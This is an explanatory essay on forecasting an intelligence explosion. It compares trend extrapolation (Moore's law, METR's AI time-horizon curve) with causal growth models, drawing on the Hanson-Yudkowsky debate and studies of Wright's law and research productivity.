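# Forecasting an intelligence explosion from measured trends or from causal growth models

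## Two readings of Moore's law

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine capability that occurs because machines do the work of improving machines. There is no completed example to measure, so forecasts of when one might come, or how fast it would go, have to rely on other evidence. Some forecasters extend the curve of a well-documented quantity, usually computing power. Others try to work out what produces the curve and then ask what changes when machines take over the research. In December 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked the economist Robin Hanson a question that separates the two methods. If computers had first been able to run a researcher as capable as a human, in real time, in 1970, would Moore's law, the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, have kept the same calendar dates from then on?

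Yudkowsky imagines a 1970 in which the engineers are themselves software, so better chips make them think faster. The real engineers of 1970 used computers for calculations, but their brains ran at a constant speed. Anyone who expects chips to improve on the same dates in both cases must believe that the pace of chip progress depends little on how fast engineers can work. Yudkowsky thought each generation of chips would arrive earlier than it really did, by a margin that grew with each generation.

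### What Moore claimed

Gordon Moore was running research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker, when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), an article about cost, for the trade magazine *Electronics*. Putting more components on one piece of silicon (mostly transistors, but Moore also counted resistors and diodes) spreads the cost of that piece over more components, so each one gets cheaper. Past some point, the chip holds so many components that flaws ruin too much of the output, and the cost per component rises again. So at any given time, there is a number of components per chip that makes each component cheapest. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965, said it had roughly doubled every year, and saw no reason for it to stop doing so for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

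Moore had little evidence for his forecast. Mollick (2006), in a history of Moore's law, counts five points on his graph, the last of which was a product that Fairchild had not yet released. At an anniversary event that Microprocessor Report (2005) transcribed, Moore recalled that he had taken a chip with about 60 components, doubled the number every year for ten years, and had no idea that the result would be at all precise. He wanted to persuade customers that integrated circuits would become the cheap way to build electronics. The industry then achieved nine of the ten doublings.

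In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore explained the growth in components per chip as the product of three factors. Between the first planar transistor of 1959 and the densest memory chip of 1975, the number of components had grown about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32, which together make 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", because designers had learned to fill space that earlier chips wasted. But the newest memory chips had hardly any wasted space left, and he thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Because he expected only the other two factors to continue as before, he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

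Moore predicted the slope correctly but overestimated the level. Charge-coupled memory chips made errors when background radiation struck them, and they failed as a product. According to Mollick, the slowdown therefore came almost at once instead of over five years.

Moore changed his method between the two papers. In 1965 he used a *measured curve*, a trend that a forecaster fits to past values of an observable quantity, usually against calendar time. In 1975 he examined the factors behind the trend and found that one was about to run out, which he could not have learned from the 1965 line. He still plotted chip area and line width against the year, as he had plotted the total, and his analysis contains no term for how many engineers the work took or how fast they did it. A *causal growth model* would need such a term, because it is a set of equations that link inputs to progress, so that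 a change in the inputs changes the forecast.

### Where the eighteen months came from

Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip, not directly its speed. A designer can use extra transistors for memory, or for several processor cores that work in parallel, without raising the chip's clock frequency. The difference became clear around 2004, when Intel backed away from higher clock frequencies because of heat and power consumption. Some commentators declared Moore's law dead, but Microprocessor Report (2004) pointed out that transistor counts were still rising.

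The popular figure of eighteen months nonetheless comes from processor speed. Dave House, who spent 22 years at Intel, explained at the 2005 event that doubling the number of transistors every two years had allowed processor performance to double about every eighteen months. Performance sold processors, so Intel promoted the shorter figure, and customers then applied it to transistors. Moore, on the same stage, credited House with the figure. He had already protested in a 1997 Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*, that he never said eighteen months. A rival story, in the 2004 article, is that people split the difference between twelve and twenty-four months. House's account is probably the better one, because it is first-hand and Moore accepted it. Moore himself estimated that transistor counts actually doubled about every 21 months after 1975.

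A difference of a few months in the assumed doubling time greatly changes a projection over decades. Microprocessor Report started each version of Moore's law from 50 transistors in 1965 and ran it forward to 2004. Doubling every twelve months gives 27.4 trillion transistors, every eighteen months 3.3 billion, and every twenty-four months 37 million. Intel's chips that year ranged from 125 million transistors in a Pentium 4 to 592 million in an expensive server chip. None of the three projections falls within that range, partly because transistor counts doubled close to yearly in the first decade and more slowly after that.

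Mollick goes further and argues that "Moore's law" is a series of different laws. It began as a statement about the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest, became one about the most complex chips on the market, then one about memory chips, and later covered processor speed as well. He finds that the density of memory chips sold from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s doubled about every 26 months. The choice of data also made the trend look smoother. Moore's 1975 graph has no points between 1965 and 1968 because he left out chips that fell well short of what manufacturing then allowed. Robert Noyce, his co-founder at Intel, reprinted the graph in 1977 for a much wider public without that qualification, so readers thought progress had been steadier than it was.

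In the 2008 debate, "Moore's law" is mostly used loosely to mean the exponential growth of computing power, with a doubling time of eighteen months "or whatever", as Yudkowsky put it. The loose sense is enough here because the disagreement is about what belongs on the horizontal axis, and it would be the same if the doubling time were twenty-one or twenty-six months.

### The same history on two clocks

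*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) sets out two hypotheses about Moore's law. The first is that computing power grows exponentially with calendar time, which Yudkowsky mockingly calls "the number of orbits of Mars around the Sun". The second is that it grows exponentially with the time researchers spend thinking, experimenting and building. Yudkowsky calls this subjective time, but *researcher time* is a plainer name.

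Write *t* for the calendar years that have passed, *y* for the years that the researchers have lived through, and *S* for computing power, starting from 1. With a doubling time of eighteen months the two hypotheses are

S = 2^(t/1.5)  and  S = 2^(y/1.5).

Every chip researcher so far has had a human brain, and human brains did not speed up between 1965 and 2008. Researchers have therefore experienced one year per calendar year. Because *y* has equalled *t*, the formulas have always given the same number, and better data on chips would not help to choose between them.

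Suppose that after six years, software researchers replace the human engineers. They are just as able but work twice as fast, and their tools and laboratory equipment keep up with them.

| Calendar years | Researcher years | Computing power if it follows calendar time | Computing power if it follows researcher time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| 9 | 12 | 64 | 256 |

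The two hypotheses give the same forecast for the first six years. Over the next three calendar years, the researchers experience six years, which is enough time for four doublings instead of two, so the forecasts differ by a factor of four. This is a mild case because the researchers speed up only once. If they moved onto each new chip as it came out, the two columns would diverge much faster.

Each column rests on an *abstraction*, a description that keeps some features of a thing and drops others so that different cases can be compared. Calendar time drops the researchers. That does no harm while they stay the same, and it is convenient because dates are easy to look up and research work is hard to measure. But it is a poor choice when the question is about changes in the researchers. Yudkowsky argues for the second reading on these grounds. He grants that the data cannot be used to choose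 between the readings, and appeals to what people already know about causes, which is that engineers design chips and the motion of the planets, which sets the calendar, plays no part.

The calendar reading still has some support, since chip firms plan by dates. Moore told Scientific American that his law had become "a self-fulfilling prophecy" because firms knew they had to stay on the curve to compete, and the industry drew up road maps for doing so. If companies aim for a date and spend whatever it takes to meet it, the date is in some sense a cause. But firms can only keep to a schedule their engineers can meet, and in the same interview Moore described each firm as trying to get ahead of the curve. A firm whose engineers suddenly worked twice as fast would be unlikely to wait for the date on the road map. Physical steps that take the same time however fast people think, such as building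 a factory, are a better reason to expect some of the old timetable to survive.

The researcher-time reading also leaves out how much the amount of research grew over those decades, while the speed of human thought stayed constant. Moore expected Intel to spend about $2.5 billion on research and development in 1997, up from about $1.9 billion the year before, and he put the industry's total at $20 to $30 billion. Advances that his colleagues once made "relatively casually" now took teams of PhDs. The same chip history therefore fits a third account, in which research effort grew very fast and each unit of it produced less progress than before. A forecaster who accepts Yudkowsky's point about the calendar still has to decide what research work consists of and how much progress more of it would bring. Scholars had given little help with these questions. Mollick quotes the sociologist Donald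 MacKenzie's complaint that there was hardly any published research on what determines the Moore's law pattern, because economists and sociologists studied its effects and took the pattern itself as natural.

### Who held what in 2008

In 1965, the year Moore's article appeared, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines, so it could build even better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion".

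Hanson and Yudkowsky debated that possibility in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's institute later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013); "foom" was the debaters' word for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools and keep the gains to itself until it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build software that would help his team build better software. Engelbart showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but a few years later he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that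 Engelbart "wasn't running on his own chips", and that his inventions had made his engineers only a little faster at inventing.

Both men were arguing about how strongly progress feeds back into research. Hanson worked from growth economics and did not merely extend curves. When Yudkowsky asked him about 1970, he pointed to his own paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which uses one of the simplest models in which growth comes from inside the economy to explore how computer-based workers would affect Moore's law. He called the paper early and crude, but thought that kind of approach was promising. Yudkowsky objected that it took Moore's law as given from outside and left out minds that think faster than people do. Hanson found the model in *Sustained Strong Recursion* "extremely stark" because it lacked items that even the simplest standard growth models include. He put more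 trust in abstractions that many researchers had already tested on familiar cases, a process he called vetting.

Yudkowsky didn't think much of Moore's law either. He called it "a red herring", denied that anyone could use it to predict when AI would arrive, and said he had little interest in how long it would last. The scenario of researchers who run on their own chips was a deliberately simple illustration of feedback, and he called it "not the tiniest bit realistic". He thought it even missed the interesting part of an intelligence explosion, because it involves minds that are faster but not smarter.

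Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, is a better example of someone who extends curves. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he plotted the computing power that a thousand dollars would buy, back to the mechanical calculators of around 1900, and projected the trend forward. He expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the "Singularity", his term for the transformation that would follow, to come in 2045. He explains the trend by arguing that each generation of technology helps to build the next, but his dates rely on the projected curves.

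Moore's law has outlasted predictions of its end, which helps explain why a forecaster would trust such a curve. Fortune (2024) recalls that some experts expected chips to stop shrinking in 2010 and others in 2020, and that chipmakers went past both dates. Moore said in 2005 that there always seemed to be a barrier two or three generations ahead, and that it receded as the industry came closer. But the researchers who got past those barriers all thought at human speed. The two readings agree only under that condition, so the researchers' success doesn't test the curve where the readings differ.

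## Fitting a measured curve and checking its record

Moore's law is famous because it lasted. Other trends stopped, and few people remember the forecasters who extended them, so one long-lived curve is weak evidence that extrapolating trends works. Applying a single procedure to many technologies and measuring its forecast errors would provide better evidence.

The forecaster chooses a quantity that people have measured in the same way for years, such as the price of a transistor, and fits a straight line to its logarithm, because the logarithm of anything that changes by a constant percentage a year follows a straight line. The slope gives the doubling or halving time. The forecaster then estimates how large the error is likely to be one year ahead, five years ahead and so on. To test that estimate, the forecaster hides the most recent years, fits the line to the earlier ones and compares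 its forecasts with the hidden measurements. If the errors are much larger than estimated, the forecast for future years needs a wider margin.

Moore gave no margin of error for his 1965 forecast, which turned out to be one doubling too high. A reader in 1965 could not have known whether to expect an error that size or a much larger one.

### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out what the stated error should be. An ordinary fitted line treats each year's deviation as a separate accident that leaves the next year unaffected. Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift. If *y* is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then each year it moves by an average step μ, the drift, plus a random shock *n*:

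y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Shocks last here, so if a shortage pushes the price up this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price. The forecast therefore starts from the latest observation rather than the fitted line, and adds the estimated drift for each year ahead. Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift by dividing the total change over the past *m* years by *m*.

The forecast can go wrong because new shocks arrive, or because the estimate of the drift was off to begin with. Write *K* for the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and τ for the number of years ahead. The expected squared error, in units of *K*², is

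(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. This term grows as the forecast reaches further ahead and shrinks as there is more history to estimate the drift from. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate *K* as well, and is close to one unless the history is very short.

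Farmer and Lafond use 37 yearly changes in transistor prices to estimate a drift of −0.50 a year (a fall of about 39% annually) and a *K* of 0.24. The ten-year forecast is a price about 150 times lower. With these numbers, the formula gives a typical error of a factor of 2.4 in either direction, or a little under two years of progress at that pace.

They tested the formula on the cost histories of 66 technologies, including memory chips, neoprene and Japanese beer. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them crude oil and nuclear electricity. For the other 53, they went back to each past year and forecast costs up to twenty years ahead, using only the five most recent yearly changes at that point. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

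The errors grew with forecast distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks tend to come in runs, so a good year is more likely to follow another good year. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by adding a single number, the same for all the technologies, the predicted and actual errors agreed well. They chose the number to produce that agreement, but this did not guarantee that one number would fit at all twenty distances, as it did. For the transistor example, the correction raises the typical ten-year error from a factor of 2.4 to about 3.3.

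Longer histories gave better forecasts, up to sixteen years, the longest span the data could properly test. Technologies that improved quickly were also more erratic, which makes computers harder to forecast. More than about eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though there were far fewer cases at that distance. Fitting cost to cumulative production instead of the date (Wright's law) would have made little difference, since *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

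The test probably makes curves look somewhat more accurate than they would be in practice, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole history to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster partway through that history couldn't have done. On the other hand, some of their data were poor (the television prices ignore improvements in quality), and cleaner data would probably have reduced the errors. Several of the histories also contain clear breaks in trend, and the measured errors include their effects. But none of those breaks came from researchers suddenly thinking faster, so the error margins don't account for that possibility.

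### The case for curves

Farmer and Lafond estimated the size of their forecast errors about correctly without using any information about how polystyrene or memory chips are made. This is a strong argument for extending curves, because a trend often continues after the explanation for it has failed. In 1975 Moore thought clever design was almost exhausted as a source of growth in the number of components per chip, but that growth continued for decades, though more slowly.

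A curve is also hard to adjust to suit the conclusion a forecaster wants. The data are usually public, and two people who agree on the quantity and the starting year will get the same slope. A causal model has many more settings that its builder can adjust. Expert judgement can stay wrong for a long time without anyone correcting it. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Critics can check a curve's forecast within a year if the measured quantity doubles every few months.

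However, two people who start their fits in different years can get very different slopes from the same data. The most closely watched curve in AI has this problem.

### METR's time horizon

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures how long tasks take skilled people, then estimates the task length at which a given AI model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's 50% *time horizon*. METR keeps the current values on its public page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

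Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, averages the times of those who succeed, and relies on estimates where it has no reliable times. The model then tries each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success probability of one half. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, because models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do. A model with a two-hour horizon also can't do everything that an employee does in two hours, because the people METR timed came to each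 task without background, like a new hire.

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, tested 14 models on it, and fitted lines to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The doubling time depended heavily on the line's start date. The last column below extends each line for a year from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025 and whose horizon METR estimated at 320 minutes.

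| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 93 hours |

The same chart therefore supports forecasts that differ almost fivefold after one year. Farmer and Lafond's results favour using the longest history, but this assumes the slope has not changed. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an early 2026 essay, a METR staff member noted that the 2019–2025 pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and wrote that forecasts made only a month earlier already felt much too conservative. In another January post, METR (2026) estimated about sixfold growth over the previous nine months, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

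The steeper lines may be unreliable too. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time in the fit that starts in 2023 is 107 to 161 days, and that alone spreads the one-year forecast from 26 to 57 hours. Switching to the new task suite also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because it lowered the scores of the GPT-4 models and raised that of GPT-5.

The scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that tasks get harder for AI linearly with the logarithm of the time they take humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's new estimates put the two GPT-4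 models at about three and a half minutes and GPT-4o at about five. The lines that start in 2023 and 2024 therefore include some easy growth that will not recur at longer horizons, which is a reason to expect the doubling time to lengthen from 89 days.

The first check came in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about twelve hours. The three lines had reached roughly 7, 8 and 9½ hours by then, so its result was above all three. But the twelve-hour figure is much less reliable than it looks.

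In March, METR (2026) explained an error it had just corrected in its fitting program. The program had penalized large values of β, which made every success curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, so removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This correction is small compared with the fivefold spread in the table. The twelve-hour figure for Opus 4.6 already includes it.

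The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than fifteen minutes, and those failures flatten the curve. When METR treated them all as passes, the estimated horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, although this hypothetical model was better than the real one. Leaving out the tasks whose descriptions are public lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Correcting for errors in the human times gave about 7 hours 40 minutes, with great uncertainty. The range from seven to twelve hours covers what all three lines predicted for February, though some of these choices would also lower the starting point. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of this, and its intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

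The suite also has too few tasks that are hard enough for the latest models. None takes people longer than 30 hours, and METR had successfully timed people on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. When METR released the enlarged suite in January, it conceded that relatively few of the tasks were beyond the latest models. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In principle a forecaster can check a curve like this within months, but all three forecasts for November 2026 are above 16 hours, so this suite cannot show which of them was right.

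The slope does seem more reliable than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the uncertainty in the times humans took on the tasks, including the failed attempts that METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out, because METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

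METR's curve is also easier to distort than a trend in transistor prices. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models' time horizons fell in 2025, and that the topics of those tasks were public. A company that trained its models on those topics could have raised their scores substantially, perhaps without meaning to.

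METR published its next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November; its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that performance is still growing exponentially on tasks where a program can check the answer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, using a different measure in an investigation of Anthropic, found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This measure combines scores from many benchmarks, so it does not settle which time-horizon line was right, but it suggests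 a change of slope, which is a reason not to rely on the oldest data. Some forecasters respond by adding feedback to the time-horizon trend, so that its doubling time shrinks as AI takes over more of the research.

### When the curve holds and the date does not

A forecast can also fail even if the curve behind it was sound. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, projected the falling price of computing power to estimate when machines would match people. He needed a figure for how much computing the brain does and put it at 10 trillion calculations per second, a conclusion he admitted he had reached "rashly". He then assumed that suitable programs would exist once the hardware was available.

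People still disagree about the date Moravec gave. During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky wrote that by Moravec's calculations AI should already have arrived, and that the supercomputers of the day were larger than Moravec had expected. Readers objected that *Mind Children* puts human equivalence forty years away, in 2028. They added that Moravec's chart of affordable hardware pointed to 2030, and that the equivalent chart in his book *Robot* (1999) pointed to about 2025.

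Much of the disagreement depends on the price of the computer. Moravec expected a ten-million-dollar supercomputer to reach 10 trillion calculations per second before 2010, and a thousand-dollar machine to do so by 2030. Yudkowsky's reading fits the first date. One reader defended the second, arguing that nobody would pay ten million dollars for a machine to do the work of a person who costs less to hire. That makes sense for ordinary jobs, though a laboratory might well pay that much to build the first such machine. The readers have the better case about what Moravec predicted, since he gave the forty-year figure himself.

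On Yudkowsky's reading, the forecast failed even though the hardware arrived ahead of schedule. Moravec may have set the brain's computing power too low, but the effect of such an error on the date is limited. With a doubling time of eighteen months, a tenfold error shifts the date by five years and a thousandfold error by fifteen. The assumption about programs has no such limit, because a chart of hardware prices doesn't show how long it takes to learn what to run. One reader suggested that Moravec could add "provided that we found the right 10 trillion calculations". That condition protects the forecast from being proved wrong, but the forecast then no longer gives a date. On the readers' interpretation, 2028 is still ahead, and Moravec may still prove close.

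Anyone who uses METR's curve to date the automation of AI research has to make a similar jump, from tasks that a program can score to a job that includes deciding what is worth doing. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the results useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's curve with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the curve implied. He has little or no evidence from Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up, because Anthropic has not released comparable data.

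## Deciding what the curve depends on

A trend can fit the calendar closely even if dates have no influence on it. It would fit about as well against any quantity that grew steadily over the same years, such as the chip industry's research spending, output or number of engineers. These quantities all give the same forecast while they keep growing at their old rates. If machines take over the research, at least one of those rates will change, so the forecaster has to decide which quantity progress depends on.

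### One history, several formulas

Suppose that computing power *S* doubles every two years, and that the total amount of research ever done on chips, *E*, doubles every six. Both start at 1, and *t* is the number of years since then:

S = 2^(t/2)  and  E = 2^(t/6).

Anyone who knows *E* can work out the date from the second equation, which gives t = 6 × log₂(E). Substituting that into the first equation removes the date altogether:

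S = 2^(3 × log₂(E)) = E³.

The same history can therefore be written as an exponential function of time or as the cube of research. After twelve years *E* is 4 and *S* is 64, which equals both 2⁶ and 4³. The formula *S* = 2^(*t*/4) × *E*^1.5 also fits, and it gives time and research equal credit. After twelve years it comes to 8 × 8, or 64. A formula like this exists for every way of dividing the credit between time and research.

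The formulas give different answers only if the growth rate changes. In the last row of this table, research has doubled every three years since year 12, instead of every six.

| Year | Research so far | Computing power if only time matters | If only research matters | If both matter equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 4 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 18 | 16 | 512 | 4,096 | 1,448 |

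Actual research does not grow this smoothly, and a year of unusually heavy research gives some evidence about which formula is right. But the evidence is weak, because one unusual year barely changes a total built up over decades.

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky called this problem underconstraint, meaning that historical data can fit an abstraction without ruling out its rivals. Moore's law was one of his examples, because calendar time, researcher time, and exponentially growing investment with diminishing returns all fit the chip data equally well. He expected the problem to be worse for economies and industries, which have many parts, than for highly regular things like atoms.

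The data do rule out some accounts, including the investment story as Yudkowsky described it in 2008, in which spending grew even faster than computing power. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) reports that Intel's investment grew exponentially but took longer to double than computing power did. The data are still consistent with a milder version of diminishing returns, in which each doubling of computing power takes more research than the one before. Under the formula S = E³, for example, each doubling takes 26% more research than the previous one.

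### Models in which ideas combine

Yudkowsky had complained that economics barely explains where new knowledge comes from. Commenters directed him to the literature on endogenous growth, in which productivity rises because of things that happen inside the economy. In the early papers he read, people make new ideas by combining old ones. If they combine them three at a time, *N* ideas give N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 combinations. Ten ideas give 120 and a thousand give about 166 million. In these models, there are far more combinations than anyone could explore, so progress depends on how many people explore them and hardly at all on how many ideas remain.

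Yudkowsky objected that the model doesn't use the formula for combinations after that step. It uses only the assumption that ideas outnumber the people who could exploit them, so a good fit to past growth supports at most that assumption. A model that combined ideas two or five at a time would have fitted just as well. Nobody had observed ideas recombining in an experiment, and Yudkowsky thought that anyone who tried to build an AI on this theory would quickly find it useless. He also doubted that ideas were so plentiful, because his friends in venture capital would have laughed at the notion of an unlimited supply of really good ones.

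He allowed that such a model might work well enough for an economy that spends the usual fraction of its income on research. But the model is historically untested for the case where research gets very cheap. Explorers are then no longer scarce, and the number and quality of the remaining ideas may begin to limit progress.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky was concluding that the field is useless as a source of abstractions, or that his own abstractions were just as good. Yudkowsky said that he was using the theory only as an example, and that anyone who criticises abstractions should also ask how well the data constrain their own. The same question applies to his use of researcher time, since chip data alone give no reason to prefer it to calendar time.

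### Moore's law against Wright's law

Calendar time had a competitor long before that debate. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later ran American aircraft production in the Second World War, proposed that the cost of building an aeroplane falls as a power of the number built so far. The usual explanation is learning by doing, in which workers and managers improve the process as they gain practice. If *x* is cumulative production, and *B*, *m* and *w* are constants that the forecaster estimates for each technology, the two laws are

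Moore: cost = B × e^(−mt)

Wright: cost = B × x^(−w).

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested these and four other formulas on 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, beer and solar panels. They used every dataset they could find with at least ten consecutive years of both unit costs and production, and the longest covered 39 years. Like Farmer and Lafond, they made forecasts from past dates and compared them with what later happened, a method called hindcasting.

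Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the laws. The test gave Wright's law a slight advantage because it supplied the true production figures for the year being forecast, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* also found Wright's law only slightly ahead.

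Nagy and colleagues tested a formula, proposed by the economist William Nordhaus, that includes both time and cumulative production and estimates the effect of each from the data. It fitted the past well, but its forecasting errors were so large and erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Such errors would be expected when many combinations of the two effects fit almost equally well, because small random variations in the data then determine which combination fits best.

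Devendra Sahal had explained the near-tie in 1979. If costs fall exponentially at rate *m* and cumulative production grows exponentially at rate *g*, replacing the date in Moore's law with production gives Wright's law with *w* = *m*/*g*. Suppose costs fall at a continuous rate of 10% a year while cumulative production grows at 30%. Then *w* is one third, and costs fall by about 21% with each doubling of production. When Nagy and colleagues fitted *w* directly for each technology, the results clustered tightly around *m*/*g*, because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

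The laws still make different predictions for a sudden rise in production growth. Cumulative production of solar panels was then doubling about every three years. If it had begun to double every two years, Wright's law would have predicted that cost would fall faster, while Moore's law would have predicted that cost would keep falling at the same rate. Nagy and colleagues could not test which law holds in such cases because their database had too few products whose production had departed from steady growth.

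### Production in wartime

Even when production does change speed, lower costs may be driving production rather than the reverse, because cheaper goods sell better. Suppose a product's cost falls by 5% a year for reasons unrelated to experience, and sales grow by 10% a year, half of that because of the lower price. An analyst who compares cost with cumulative production will still find that cost falls by 29% with each doubling.

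For *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) looked for a case in which price had little effect on demand, and chose American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, and a War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Output also rose steeply, levelled off and fell, so cumulative production did not simply track time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month in September, and had cut output sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car still kept falling, which suggests that total experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

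For each month in three sets of records, they split the percentage fall in cost into a part proportional to the growth in experience (cumulative production, with an allowance for units made before the war) and a constant part that they attributed to the passage of time.

| What the records measure | Number of series | Cost reduction per doubling of experience | Share of the fall in cost credited to time |
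|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost of individual products | 523 | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices by branch of the War Department | 7 | 7% | 54% |

Experience and time therefore deserve roughly equal credit overall. If the time trend were left out, each doubling of experience would appear to cut the unit costs of the 523 products by 7% instead of 4%. Leaving out experience is just as serious a mistake. Someone who extended a pre-war cost curve by date alone would have missed the extra savings from the surge in orders.

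The split is less certain than the table suggests. Experience and time were still considerably correlated, though less than in most peacetime data. When Lafond and colleagues gave each branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared in the contract price data, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out their main estimate. They also had to estimate how much of each product its makers had built before the war, and other reasonable assumptions could raise time's share to about 70%.

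"Time" here covers every cause that did not vary with production of the particular item, including knowledge from other industries and general improvements in the economy. "Experience" can also include causes other than learning. An earlier study of the wartime Liberty ships found that better equipment explained most of a gain that economists had credited to learning. Lafond and colleagues had no monthly figures for research on each product, but they note that war research grew very fast and could have contributed to both shares.

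This matters for an intelligence explosion because some of the progress credited to time may come from research in other fields. That part of progress would speed up if AI sped up research in every field, but most of it would continue at its old pace if AI sped up only chip design.

### Counting chip researchers

*Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) points out that if an industry's research budget grows along with its output, a curve that relates cost to output alone wrongly attributes savings from research to production. To predict the effect of more research, a forecaster needs a measure of research.

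In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measure research productivity for chips. They divide the research spending of the main semiconductor firms by the wages of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have paid for. Without this division, a general rise in salaries would look like a rise in research. They define research productivity as the growth rate of transistors per chip divided by this number.

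The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from the early 1970s to 2014, doubling about every two years. The number of researchers needed to sustain that growth rose more than 18-fold. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell to about one eighteenth of its early-1970s level, an average decline of 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and that it fell at more than 85% of the firms they examined. They suggest that it fell so fast in semiconductors because the industry expanded its research so much and used up the easier ideas sooner.

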